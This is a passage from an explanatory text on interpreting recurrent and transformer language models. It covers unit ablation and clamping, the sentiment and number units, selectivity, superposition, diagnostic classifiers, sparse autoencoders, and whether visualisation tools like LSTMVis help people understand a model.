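A unit's activation can match a pattern over millions of characters without affecting any prediction. To test whether the unit has an effect, researchers change its activation and recompute the probabilities. Setting the activation to zero is called ablation, and holding it at another chosen value is called clamping.

### Two runs over the same text

The program runs the model over a text and saves the probabilities at every character. It then reruns the model over the same text, but overwrites the unit's activation before any other part of the network uses it. The network recomputes everything that depends on that activation, including later hidden states. The difference between the two sets of probabilities is the effect of the change.

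For example, the toy model gave ")" a probability of 59% after "if(a". Suppose a unit in its last layer has an activation of 0.5 at that point, and output weights of 4 for ")" and 0 for the other characters. Setting the unit to zero lowers the logit of ")" by 2, and the probability falls to 16%. Clamping the unit at 1 instead raises the logit by 2, and the probability rises to 91%.

The output weights would give the same numbers without a second run, but only for a last-layer unit and only for the next character. A second run also works for units in lower layers, such as unit 72 in Grafeneder's small JavaScript model, and it includes effects that appear in the output only several characters later.

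In an LSTM, the effect depends on which of the unit's two states the program overwrites. If it sets the bracket unit's hidden state to zero only at the "a", the cell state still holds the memory of the bracket, and the unit can pass it on again at the next character. Setting the cell state to zero erases that memory, and ")" may stay unlikely until another bracket opens. In Grafeneder's models, the program would have to change the unit at all 20 positions of every window, because changing it at only one would leave 19 values that still reach the output.

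A combined chart could draw the original probability of ")" as a solid line and the recomputed one as a dashed line in the same colour. Both runs need the same text. If the altered model generated its own, the lines would no longer be comparable once its text diverged from the original. Letting the altered model generate its own text is also a useful test, but the results need to be shown as two texts side by side instead of two lines.

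Grafeneder's exported file holds only values from the unchanged network, so it can't be used to draw the dashed line. If the vocabulary has 100 characters, including the recomputed probabilities for all 1,800 units of the large JavaScript model would add 18 million numbers to the file for 100 characters of text. Running the network in the browser, as Carter and colleagues did for handwriting, would avoid storing these numbers.

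Comparing the two lines shows whether the unit affects the probability of "s", which the original chart does not show. If the unit only reacts to "s" after the program has drawn it, only shares a cause with the prediction, or matches it by accident, the dashed line for "s" lies on top of the solid one. If the dashed line is lower, the unit was making "s" more likely, at least in that network and on that text.

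### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, held one unit at a fixed value in a network similar to Karpathy's but much larger. The network is a multiplicative LSTM, a variant of the LSTM, with one layer of 4,096 units, and it reads text as bytes. They trained it for a month on 82 million Amazon reviews, with no task except predicting the next byte.

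They then trained a simple classifier to separate positive from negative reviews using the units' values at the end of each review. The classifier needed surprisingly few units, and one of them tracked sentiment. Classifying IMDB film reviews with only a cut-off on that unit's value was 92.30% accurate, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the post that announced the result, includes a Karpathy-style chart that colours each character from red (negative) to green (positive). The colour shifts sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous". In a sentence that ends "got lost in the film", the value drops after "lost" and again at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no sentiment.

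The evidence so far is only correlational. To test whether the unit affects the text, Radford and colleagues fixed it at +1 or −1 at every step while the model generated reviews. They print five reviews for each setting. Those generated at +1 include lines such as "Best hammock ever!", while one generated at −1 includes "A waste of time and money." However, three of the five negative reviews open with praise, including one that starts "great product but no seller". Radford and colleagues suggest this may reflect the training data, which has over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

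The negative samples are more informative, because an unaltered model would presumably write mostly positive reviews anyway, so the positive samples may owe little to the clamping. The paper gives no samples from the unaltered model, no count of how often the clamping worked, and no samples with some other unit clamped. It also describes the clamped value as the unit's hidden state, which in a standard LSTM can approach +1 or −1 but never reach them. The experiment is good evidence that the unit can steer the text when set to an extreme value, but it is less clear how much the unit does so at its ordinary values.

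Radford and colleagues also concluded that the unit holds almost all of the model's information about sentiment, because adding the other 4,095 units improved accuracy by only 0.58 points. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked this by training new classifiers without the unit:

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
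|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment unit made almost no difference, so the other units must contain much of the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. On the Stanford data, most of these sets did better than the sentiment unit alone.

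This refutes the claim that nearly all the information is in one unit, but it doesn't undermine the clamping experiment. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's input and left the language model as it was. A new classifier can learn to use information that the language model's own output weights don't use. Neither paper reports setting the unit to zero inside the language model and measuring how much worse the model predicts reviews.

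Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the model's final state depends heavily on the last few words. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every test example lowered the all-units classifier's accuracy on the Stanford data from 92% to 52%. Although this result is for all the units together, it fits Radford and colleagues' description of their unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, a narrower description than "the sentiment of the review".

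### Two number units

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) set each of a network's 1,300 units to zero in turn, measured the effect, and only then looked at the activations of the important units. The network is an LSTM with two layers of 650 units that reads whole words, not characters.

Their test was subject-verb agreement. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", although "cars" is closer. The network passes if it gives "greets" a higher probability than "greet". Lakretz and colleagues generated 600 sentences for each combination of sentence structure and singular or plural nouns. Two units, numbers 776 and 988, stood out:

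| Start of a typical sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100% | little change | little change |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | little change |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | little change | 54.0% |

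("Little change" means a drop of less than 10%, for which the paper gives no figure.)

Without unit 776, the network does little better than guessing in most of the hard sentences with a plural subject. Removing unit 988 has the same effect when the subject is singular. No other unit had this effect consistently. Both units are in the second layer, and their output weights also fit these results, since each unit has clearly different weights for singular and plural verbs, with signs that favour the right form.

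The effect of removing a unit depended heavily on the text. On a set of natural sentences that other researchers had collected, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 had no large effect. Unit 988's importance showed up only in sentences designed to require it. Similarly, a dashed line in a combined chart could fail to show a bracket unit's importance if the displayed text had no bracket that was hard to close.

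Removing single units barely lowered accuracy on easy sentences such as "the boy greets", because other units also carry grammatical number. Lakretz and colleagues found ten units in the second layer that track the number of the most recent noun. Setting all ten to zero lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than doing the same to random sets of ten units, of which they tested 1,000. Testing only single units would have missed this effect.

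Unit 1150 seems to control how long the network stores information about the subject. Its activation rises between the subject and the verb and drops right after the verb, even when another clause comes in between. Its weights into the forget gates of the two number units are 8 and 11 standard deviations above average, and its weights into their input gates are 16 and 7 standard deviations below. High activation in unit 1150 therefore helps both number units keep their current values when new nouns appear.

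The causal evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the number units. Lakretz and colleagues found unit 1150 by looking for units whose activations help predict the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure. They ablated these units as a group, which in four of five tests hurt agreement significantly more than ablating random groups did. The evidence for unit 1150's own role comes from its weights and the shape of its activation.

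### Are readable units more important?

Grafeneder and Karpathy looked for units with a clear pattern, while Lakretz and colleagues looked for units with a large effect. The two searches would find the same units if readable units tended to be important. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested whether they do in three networks that classify images.

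They measured how closely each unit is tied to one class of images, such as cats:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Each unit was then set to zero, and the increase in the network's loss was recorded.

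In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though almost all of this correlation came from the early layers. In the largest network, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others. Many highly selective units could be removed with hardly any effect.

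This is a reason not to assume that a readable unit is important, but it doesn't directly apply to units that track brackets and quotation marks. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for the classes the networks had to output, and say that units selective for other features might behave differently. Unit 776 is both readable and important.

The result also depends on removing units one at a time. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), other researchers who removed several units together found signs that selectivity is beneficial, and redundancy between units may explain the difference. In an experiment described in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training instead of ablating units. They found that networks don't need to learn selectivity and sometimes do better without it. However, *On the special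 role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective units matter in the first passes through the data, an effect that ablating units in a finished network can't show.

Morcos and colleagues also found that removing units did more damage to networks that had memorised their training data than to networks that had learned general patterns. Three of Grafeneder's four models are overfitted, so single units might matter more in them than in a better model. But networks trained with dropout lost little accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the share dropped in training. Grafeneder's models were trained with half their units dropped, so setting one unit out of hundreds to zero might change very little, even if its bars in the chart are striking.

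### How the result can mislead

If two units have the same effect, removing one shows only part of their combined effect. In the earlier example of two units that both raise the probability of "s", removing either one lowers it by 11 percentage points, and removing both lowers it by 66. A small gap between the solid and dashed lines therefore doesn't prove that the unit is unimportant. Testing every pair of units would help, but the large JavaScript model has about 1.6 million pairs.

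The replacement value also affects the result. Zero is a natural choice for the image networks that Morcos and colleagues studied, where it means a unit is off. Even there, they found that replacing units with their average activation did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. In an LSTM, a unit might be at 0.9 inside brackets and −0.9 outside, and pass through zero only briefly if at all. Setting it to zero gives the rest of the network an input it rarely received in training, and a strange prediction might result from that unfamiliar input.

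A replacement value taken from a real passage would be better than zero. If the unit's activation is 0.9 inside brackets and −0.9 outside them, the program could test whether the unit makes ")" more likely inside brackets by changing the 0.9 to −0.9. With an output weight of 2 for ")", this lowers the logit by 3.6, whereas setting the unit to zero lowers it by only 1.8. The 3.6 is how much the unit's contribution to the logit differs between the inside and outside of brackets, which is what a viewer looking for a bracket unit wants to know.

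A large effect also doesn't show what a unit represents. Removing a unit whose activation never changes could greatly lower the probability of ")", even though the unit carries no information about brackets. Removing a unit that strongly affects the gates of other units may make every prediction worse. The chart should therefore show how the change affects the probabilities of other characters, and how much the same change to randomly chosen units affects the probability of ")".

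Effects on other predictions are easy to overlook. Belinkov and Glass describe an experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, who adjusted an LSTM's activations in the middle of a sentence whenever a classifier used them to predict the subject's number incorrectly. The model then got the verb right more often, and the improvement lasted for the rest of the sentence. Giulianelli and colleagues did not report whether the model's predictions improved or worsened overall.

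### Line breaks in a current type of model

Karpathy and colleagues identified their line-length unit from its activation. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, published in October 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of line length, and tested their explanation by changing the model's internal values. Haiku is a transformer that reads tokens rather than characters, so it has to infer how many characters are in a line. When the researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model was predicting the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

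They found no single unit that counts. They averaged the model's internal values in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150, and the averages form a twisting curve. Six directions, each a weighted combination of many units, account for 95% of the variation among the averages.

The ablation set this small group of counting directions to zero in one early layer, and a control did the same with random directions. Removing the counting directions had a large effect on the predictions only where the next token was a line break. This is much stronger evidence than a general loss of accuracy would be, because it shows that these directions matter for line breaks in particular.

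The researchers then did the equivalent of clamping on a passage with lines of up to 50 characters. The current line has 42, and the next word, with its space and full stop, needs ten, so the model correctly predicts a line break. They subtracted the average values for a count of 42 and added those for another count, at the last two tokens in three early layers. Changing only the six directions was enough to change the prediction. Using averages from real text avoids much of the problem with setting values to zero.

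The researchers argue that a single number would store the count poorly because it would need either a huge range or very small steps to keep 150 counts apart. The imaginary LSTM counter described earlier has this problem because it shrinks by 3% at every character. It falls by 0.03 at the first character of a line but by only 0.004 at the 70th, where the model has to predict whether another word fits. A single cell could roughly indicate that the end of the line is near, but other cells would probably have to supply the precision.

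Haiku spreads both the storage and the calculation of the count across several components. Five attention heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%. Other heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and each is most sensitive at a different distance from the end of the line. A chart of any one unit would probably show little of this calculation, and removing that unit would probably change little.

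T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same behaviour in models that anyone can download, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. These models also read tokens. The four versions of GPT-2 predicted only 12% to 20% of the line breaks, while models from Google's Gemma 2 family predicted 71% to 78%. T-Tech suspects that differences in the training text explain the gap. Size isn't the main reason, since a 410-million-parameter version of Pythia reached 64% and the much larger GPT-2 XL only 20%.

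In the three models where T-Tech looked for individual features that track position in the line, the strongest features each peak at a different point and together cover almost the whole line. This supports the idea that the count is spread across many features rather than held in a single counter. But T-Tech did not change the models' internal values, so the only causal evidence still comes from Haiku.

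### Training models to use fewer connections

Researchers at OpenAI tried to make the mechanism smaller instead of searching for it in an ordinary model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each unit is connected to only a few others. The researchers tested the models on simple tasks, including closing quotes and brackets. These models also read tokens rather than characters.

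For each task, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining units and connections, called a circuit, are enough for the task. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models with a similar loss. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit, performance on the tasks fell severely.

The first test shows that the circuit can do the task without the rest of the model, and the second shows that the rest can't do it well without the circuit. The sentiment unit might have passed a version of the first test and failed the second, since a classifier did well with that unit alone and equally well without it. A combined chart could let viewers run both tests by selecting a group of units and removing either that group or everything else.

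Even in these models, the mechanism is a group of connected parts, not a single unit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models, where one weight may take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. The small circuits are partly a product of the unusual training, so they don't show that an ordinary network such as Grafeneder's has a compact circuit for closing brackets. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* offers a possible link between sparse and dense models. The researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that convert the internal values of either model into those of the other.

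## Why many units show no pattern

Many of the units Grafeneder clicked through followed no pattern she could see, and Kementchedjhieva and Lopez found a meaningful pattern in only about 40 of their 256 units. Some of the others may do nothing useful, but a unit can matter to the predictions even if its bar chart shows no clear pattern.

One possible reason is distributed coding, where the network spreads a piece of information over many units, so each carries only a little of it. Another is mixed coding, where one unit serves several unrelated patterns. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. A unit may also follow a single pattern that people have no name for, such as how often the last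 three letters end an English noun, in which case its bars would look random even though they follow an exact rule.

Training can favour mixed coding when a network has too few units. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have units by giving each feature its own direction, a fixed weighted combination of units. For example, two units can represent three features using directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is present at a strength of 1, the reading along its direction is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5, so a cut-off at zero identifies it. If two features are present at that strength, their readings drop to 0.5, and if all three are, every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works best for features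 that rarely occur together.

Even without superposition, a model can achieve a lower loss when a neuron responds to more than one situation. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron switches on in only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability equally among the other three, for an average loss of 0.82. If the neuron switches on in two situations, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss falls to 0.69.

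### Brackets along a diagonal

Suppose two units both respond to brackets and to letters. Being inside brackets adds 0.3 to each unit, and being outside subtracts 0.3. A letter also adds 0.5 to unit 1 and subtracts 0.5 from unit 2, while any other character does the reverse. After each character of "a+(b+c)+d", the values are:

| Character | Inside brackets | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
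| a | no | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| + | no | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| ( | yes | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| b | yes | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| + | yes | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| c | yes | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| ) | no | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| + | no | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| d | no | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

In Grafeneder's chart, unit 1 would have green bars at the letters and red bars everywhere else, so a viewer would probably call it a letter unit. The best cut-off on either unit alone correctly classifies only seven of the nine characters as inside or outside the brackets, while a cut-off on the sum of the two units classifies all nine correctly. On a graph with one unit on each axis, the sum measures position along the diagonal, and the points for characters inside the brackets don't overlap in that direction with the points for characters outside them.

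The output layer can use the diagonal as easily as it uses a single unit. If both units have an output weight of 3 for ")", together they add 1.8 to its logit inside brackets and −1.8 outside, whatever the character. If unit 1 were set to zero, the contribution would be 2.4 at the "+" inside the brackets and −0.6 at the "b". This ablation would show that unit 1 matters, but not that the two units together track brackets.

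Real units may mix far more than two properties. If a unit mixes ten unrelated properties equally, its correlation with each is about 0.32 (ignoring the effect of tanh). A search through 1,800 units could easily find a correlation this strong by chance in a chart of 100 characters.

### What favours single units

An LSTM's weight matrices combine units freely, but its gates and tanh act on each unit separately. This gives some reason to plot single units rather than arbitrary directions in activation space.

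Suppose the two units in the example store their values in their cell states. Both forget gates have to stay near 1 to preserve the open-bracket signal. But then the cells also keep old information about letters, which may be wrong at the next character, so the network has to cancel it with new candidate values. If the gates differ, the bracket signal becomes distorted. With a forget gate of 0.5 for unit 1 and 1 for unit 2, the stored sum falls from 0.6 to 0.2 after the "b" but rises to 0.7 after the "+" inside the brackets.

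A unit that stores only the bracket avoids both problems, because its one forget gate can hold the memory and then clear it. Information that has to last, such as an open bracket or quotation, is thus a good candidate for its own unit. This may be why several of the clearest units that Karpathy and colleagues found store information of this kind.

Transformers provide related evidence. Each layer of a transformer contains an MLP, which applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately and then mixes the results through a table of weights. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for the parts of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. They found that circuits built from neurons before the mixing were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP's outputs, and they suggest this is because the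 nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. An LSTM's hidden state also comes straight from operations on separate units, so the same argument should apply to it.

This is a good reason to include single units in an analysis, but it doesn't show that a person can interpret them one by one. Even with an improved method, Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to account almost fully for this one grammatical task.

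### Testing a guess against all the units

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema began with plots like Karpathy's and found them insufficient. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (2017), they trained recurrent networks to solve arithmetic problems such as "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )", reading one word or bracket at a time. In a 15-unit gated recurrent unit network, a simpler relative of the LSTM, the activations of two units changed sharply whenever the calculation switched from adding to subtracting. The output weights showed that only one of these units had much influence on the answer.

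The researchers compared the network with two possible methods to see how it reached its answers. The first solves the innermost brackets first and stores the unfinished outer calculation. The second keeps a running total and reverses signs where necessary. After "three" in "(five minus ((two minus three) plus seven))", the first method has a current result of −1, the value inside the innermost brackets, while the second has a running total of 6.

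For each method, Hupkes and colleagues trained a diagnostic classifier, a linear model that predicts the method's intermediate values from all 15 units. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the correlation between predicted and correct values was 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the innermost-brackets method. The network therefore seems to keep something close to a running total, although the match is imperfect, especially in expressions such as "(5 − (2 + (3 − 1)))", where the brackets nest towards the right.

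A diagnostic classifier for "inside brackets" would find the diagonal in the two-unit example by giving both units the same weight. A combined chart could then show the weighted sum as a single row of bars. But the classifier would need to be trained on much more text than one chart displays, because with 1,800 units it has enough weights to fit almost any labelling of 100 characters, even a random one. And as in Antverg and Belinkov's study, finding information in the units doesn't show that the network uses it.

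Diagnostic classifiers can only test for patterns that someone has already thought of. A linear classifier can also miss information that isn't stored along a direction in the network's activations. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) reports that recurrent networks can store information non-linearly.

### Learning the directions

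A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being told what they represent. It is a small, separate network that takes another network's activations and rewrites them as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. It then tries to reconstruct the original activations from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e)$$
$$\hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one position, and $f$ is the list of learned features. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the table $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and the $b$s are constants. Training leaves the original network alone and adjusts only the autoencoder, to minimise

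$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The left-hand term penalises reconstruction errors. The other penalises active features, so that each position uses few of them, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The directions have a fixed length, since otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by making the features smaller and the directions longer. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fixed the number of active features instead of using a penalty.

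Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on activations from 8 billion positions, and focused on a version with 4,096 features.

In the two-unit example, an autoencoder could use one feature for "inside brackets", with a value of 0.85 inside and 0 outside, and another for "letter", with a value of 1.41 at letters and 0 elsewhere. These two features would reconstruct both units' activations exactly, and a chart of the bracket feature would show the pattern a viewer hopes to see in a bracket unit.

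However, training might not find these features. An autoencoder with room for four features could use a separate one for each combination, such as "letter inside brackets". Only one feature would then be active at a time, with a value of 0.82. If all four combinations are equally common, the values of the original two features add up to 1.13 on average, so the penalty is lower for the four combination features. Both sets of features reconstruct the activations perfectly, so a perfect reconstruction doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found the features a person would choose.

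### Feature pages

Like the charts of hidden units, pages that describe learned features show activations along a text with the model's output. Bricken and colleagues published visualisations for all the features from 90 autoencoders. The visualisations show passages that activate each feature and the feature's effects on the next-token logits. Another view lists every feature active on each token of 25 passages.

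Each line in Grafeneder's chart shows the probability that the whole network gave a character at each position. The output side of a feature page instead shows how much the feature itself raises or lowers each token's logit. The program calculates this by multiplying the feature's direction by the output weights, which is direct logit attribution for a direction instead of a unit. The result is one list for the feature, which is the same at every position.

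In the two-unit example, the bracket feature adds 0.6 to both units. Each unit has an output weight of 3 for ")", so the feature raises that logit by 3.6. The letter feature adds 1 to unit 1 and subtracts 1 from unit 2, so it doesn't change the logit for ")". A chart of unit 1 and the probability of ")" would not separate the effects of the two features.

A feature page doesn't show what the model predicted in a particular passage, so a chart of both feature activations and predictions would be more useful than a chart of either alone.

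A feature's effect on the output is also a partial check on the feature. Bricken and colleagues point out that the autoencoder never uses these effects in training. If a feature is active inside brackets and also raises the probability of ")", that effect is independent support for the name "inside brackets".

### Doubts about learned features

Researchers have questioned whether sparse autoencoders find features that the network really uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones an autoencoder recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The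 features they recovered were almost all among the most common.

Korznikov and colleagues then tested autoencoders on a real model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. They compared normal training with a version that had to keep every feature's direction close to a random starting point:

| Measure | Normal training | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well short descriptions predict features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
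| Finding a named concept in one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The scores are uncomfortably close, but each "near random" direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning in 2,304 dimensions. Fixing the directions completely lowered the reconstruction score to 0.58. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

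David Chanin's audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, supports this criticism. He concludes that two measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests, should not be used, and that the others are noisier than researchers had assumed.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that autoencoders often score about as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones. According to the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the result but thought the scoring method partly explained it. One likely reason for the result is that even an untrained network's activations depend on the current token, so an autoencoder can find features for single tokens, which are also the easiest to describe. An untrained LSTM could similarly yield a feature for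 "s", so a feature for "inside brackets" would be better evidence that the network has learned something.

Learned features also have to be more useful than simpler alternatives. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested sparse autoencoders on 113 classification tasks and found that they did no better than ordinary logistic regression. Someone who can already name the pattern they are looking for may therefore be better off with a diagnostic classifier.

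Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many learned features nearly duplicate single neurons. They studied transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. In the late layers of Gemma models, features that closely match one neuron accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. In one layer of a 4-billion-parameter model, they increased the number of features from 32,000 to a million, but the number that reappeared when they trained from a different random start rose only from 9,800 to 22,000. That is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately.

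The overlap extends to line breaks. Of eight features in Gemma 3 4B that clearly peak at one position in a line, seven follow the activation of a single neuron. Charts of single units could therefore show parts of a count that is spread over many units.

Learned features still have advantages over individual neurons. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but noticeably harder over their full range. For example, Gemma 3 4B represents "red" with three neurons that also respond to other things, and the transcoder combines neurons into a cleaner feature.

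### Sparse autoencoders for recurrent networks

There appears to be no published sparse autoencoder for a character-level LSTM. The closest examples use Mamba, a newer recurrent model that reads tokens. *Towards Universality* (2024) and *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) both train autoencoders on Mamba to compare its features with a transformer's. The 2026 study uses the vectors that pass between Mamba's layers, not the memory inside each layer.

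*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) examines the memory itself. In Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, the memory is a table of numbers, and each token adds a small table to it. Young trained an autoencoder whose features have the same shape as these added tables. Replacing an added table with a learned feature kept the model's final prediction closer to the original than deleting the table did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions.

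Young also retrained the autoencoders from different random starts. They produced similar numbers of each broad type of feature, but less than 1% of the individual features matched. A learned feature can apparently be a good replacement without being the only possible one, just as either list of features would work for the two units that track brackets and letters.

The experiment would be small for an LSTM like Karpathy's. With eight features per unit, as in Bricken and colleagues' main example, a layer of 512 units would need 4,096 features. Training a second autoencoder from a different random start would show which features are stable, and training another on an LSTM with random weights would show which features don't depend on what the network has learned.

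## Whether the charts help people understand a model

A chart can show a unit's activations accurately and still mislead readers about the model. Whether it helps depends on what they want from it. A teacher might use it to show how an LSTM works, a researcher might use it to look for hypotheses to test, and someone who depends on a model might use it to decide whether to trust that model.

These uses need different evidence. If a chart is good for teaching, people who learn from it should answer questions about LSTMs better than people who spend the same time with a textbook. If it is good for research, enough of the hypotheses it suggests should survive testing to justify the effort, even if most turn out to be wrong. If it is good for deciding when to trust a model, people who use it should accept the model's correct predictions more readily than its mistakes.

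Grafeneder introduces her thesis with the example of a program that predicts a patient has flu and highlights the symptoms behind the prediction. The highlighting makes it easier for a doctor to trust the program, which is useful only if the program is trustworthy. Suppose a model is right 62% of the time, and a user who sees a display accepts 90% of both its right and wrong answers because of it. Only 62% of the accepted answers are still right. If the user accepted 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones, 83% of the accepted answers would be right.

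Grafeneder found the patterns herself and concluded from them that her method "performs very well". The thesis reports no study with other users, so it doesn't show whether other people would find the same patterns or understand the model better after using the chart.

### Searching for similar passages

Grafeneder's design drew partly on *LSTMVis*, a tool by Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016). They distinguish three groups: architects, who design networks; trainers, who apply known designs to their own field; and end users, who only run finished models. They built LSTMVis for architects and trainers and left end users, who are the most likely to need help with trust, to future work.

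The tool draws each unit's activation as a line along the text. The user marks a span and sets a threshold, and the tool selects the units whose activations stay at or above the threshold throughout the span. In one example, the span is "a little prince", and raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 narrows the selection. The user can narrow it further by requiring activations to be below the threshold at the words just before and after the span.

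The tool then searches the whole data set for other spans where the same units are on and lists the 50 best matches. It ranks them by how many of the selected units they share, and breaks ties by how few extra units are on. If the user's span selects units 3, 8 and 20, a span with exactly those three on ranks above one where unit 41 is also on, and both rank above a span with only units 3 and 8 on.

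Showing the matching passages improves on looking at one unit over 100 characters, because the user immediately sees other text that might contradict a guess. If someone marks text inside brackets and half the matches are quotations, "inside brackets" is too narrow a name for the pattern. However, the threshold excludes units that are strongly negative during the marked text, even though the sign of an LSTM unit is arbitrary.

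Strobelt and colleagues tried the tool on an artificial language of nested brackets, in which each digit gives the current depth, up to four. They selected "(4" and found several units that were on together at the fourth level. Since they knew the right answer beforehand, this is a good check that the tool can find a real pattern. In a word-level model trained on newspaper text, selecting "a very marked improvement" brought up only other noun phrases.

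Few single units in the text and DNA models were readable, apart from those for quotes, brackets and commas. By choosing brackets, Grafeneder may therefore have made single units look more informative than they usually are. In a model trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, however, some single units stayed active through a whole chord progression.

The most practical result came from a genomics researcher, who noticed that one layer of his network used very few of its units and that another had faults caused by a badly aligned layer. These observations helped him plan later experiments.

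The rest of the evaluation measures interest in the tool. The website had about 5,600 visitors in its first week, and after 300 days around 400 programmers had starred the code on GitHub and more than 95 had copied it. Only about 10% of users tried the online demonstration, and most of them kept to the data sets from the introductory video. Strobelt and colleagues report no controlled comparison with another method. A high-school student used the tool to learn about recurrent networks, but the researchers had not designed it for teaching and did not test what the student learned.

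Some users who trained models asked to see the model's top predictions next to the units, and Strobelt and colleagues added them. This modestly supports Grafeneder's idea of combining the two, because these specialists wanted both kinds of information.

### Grouping units with words

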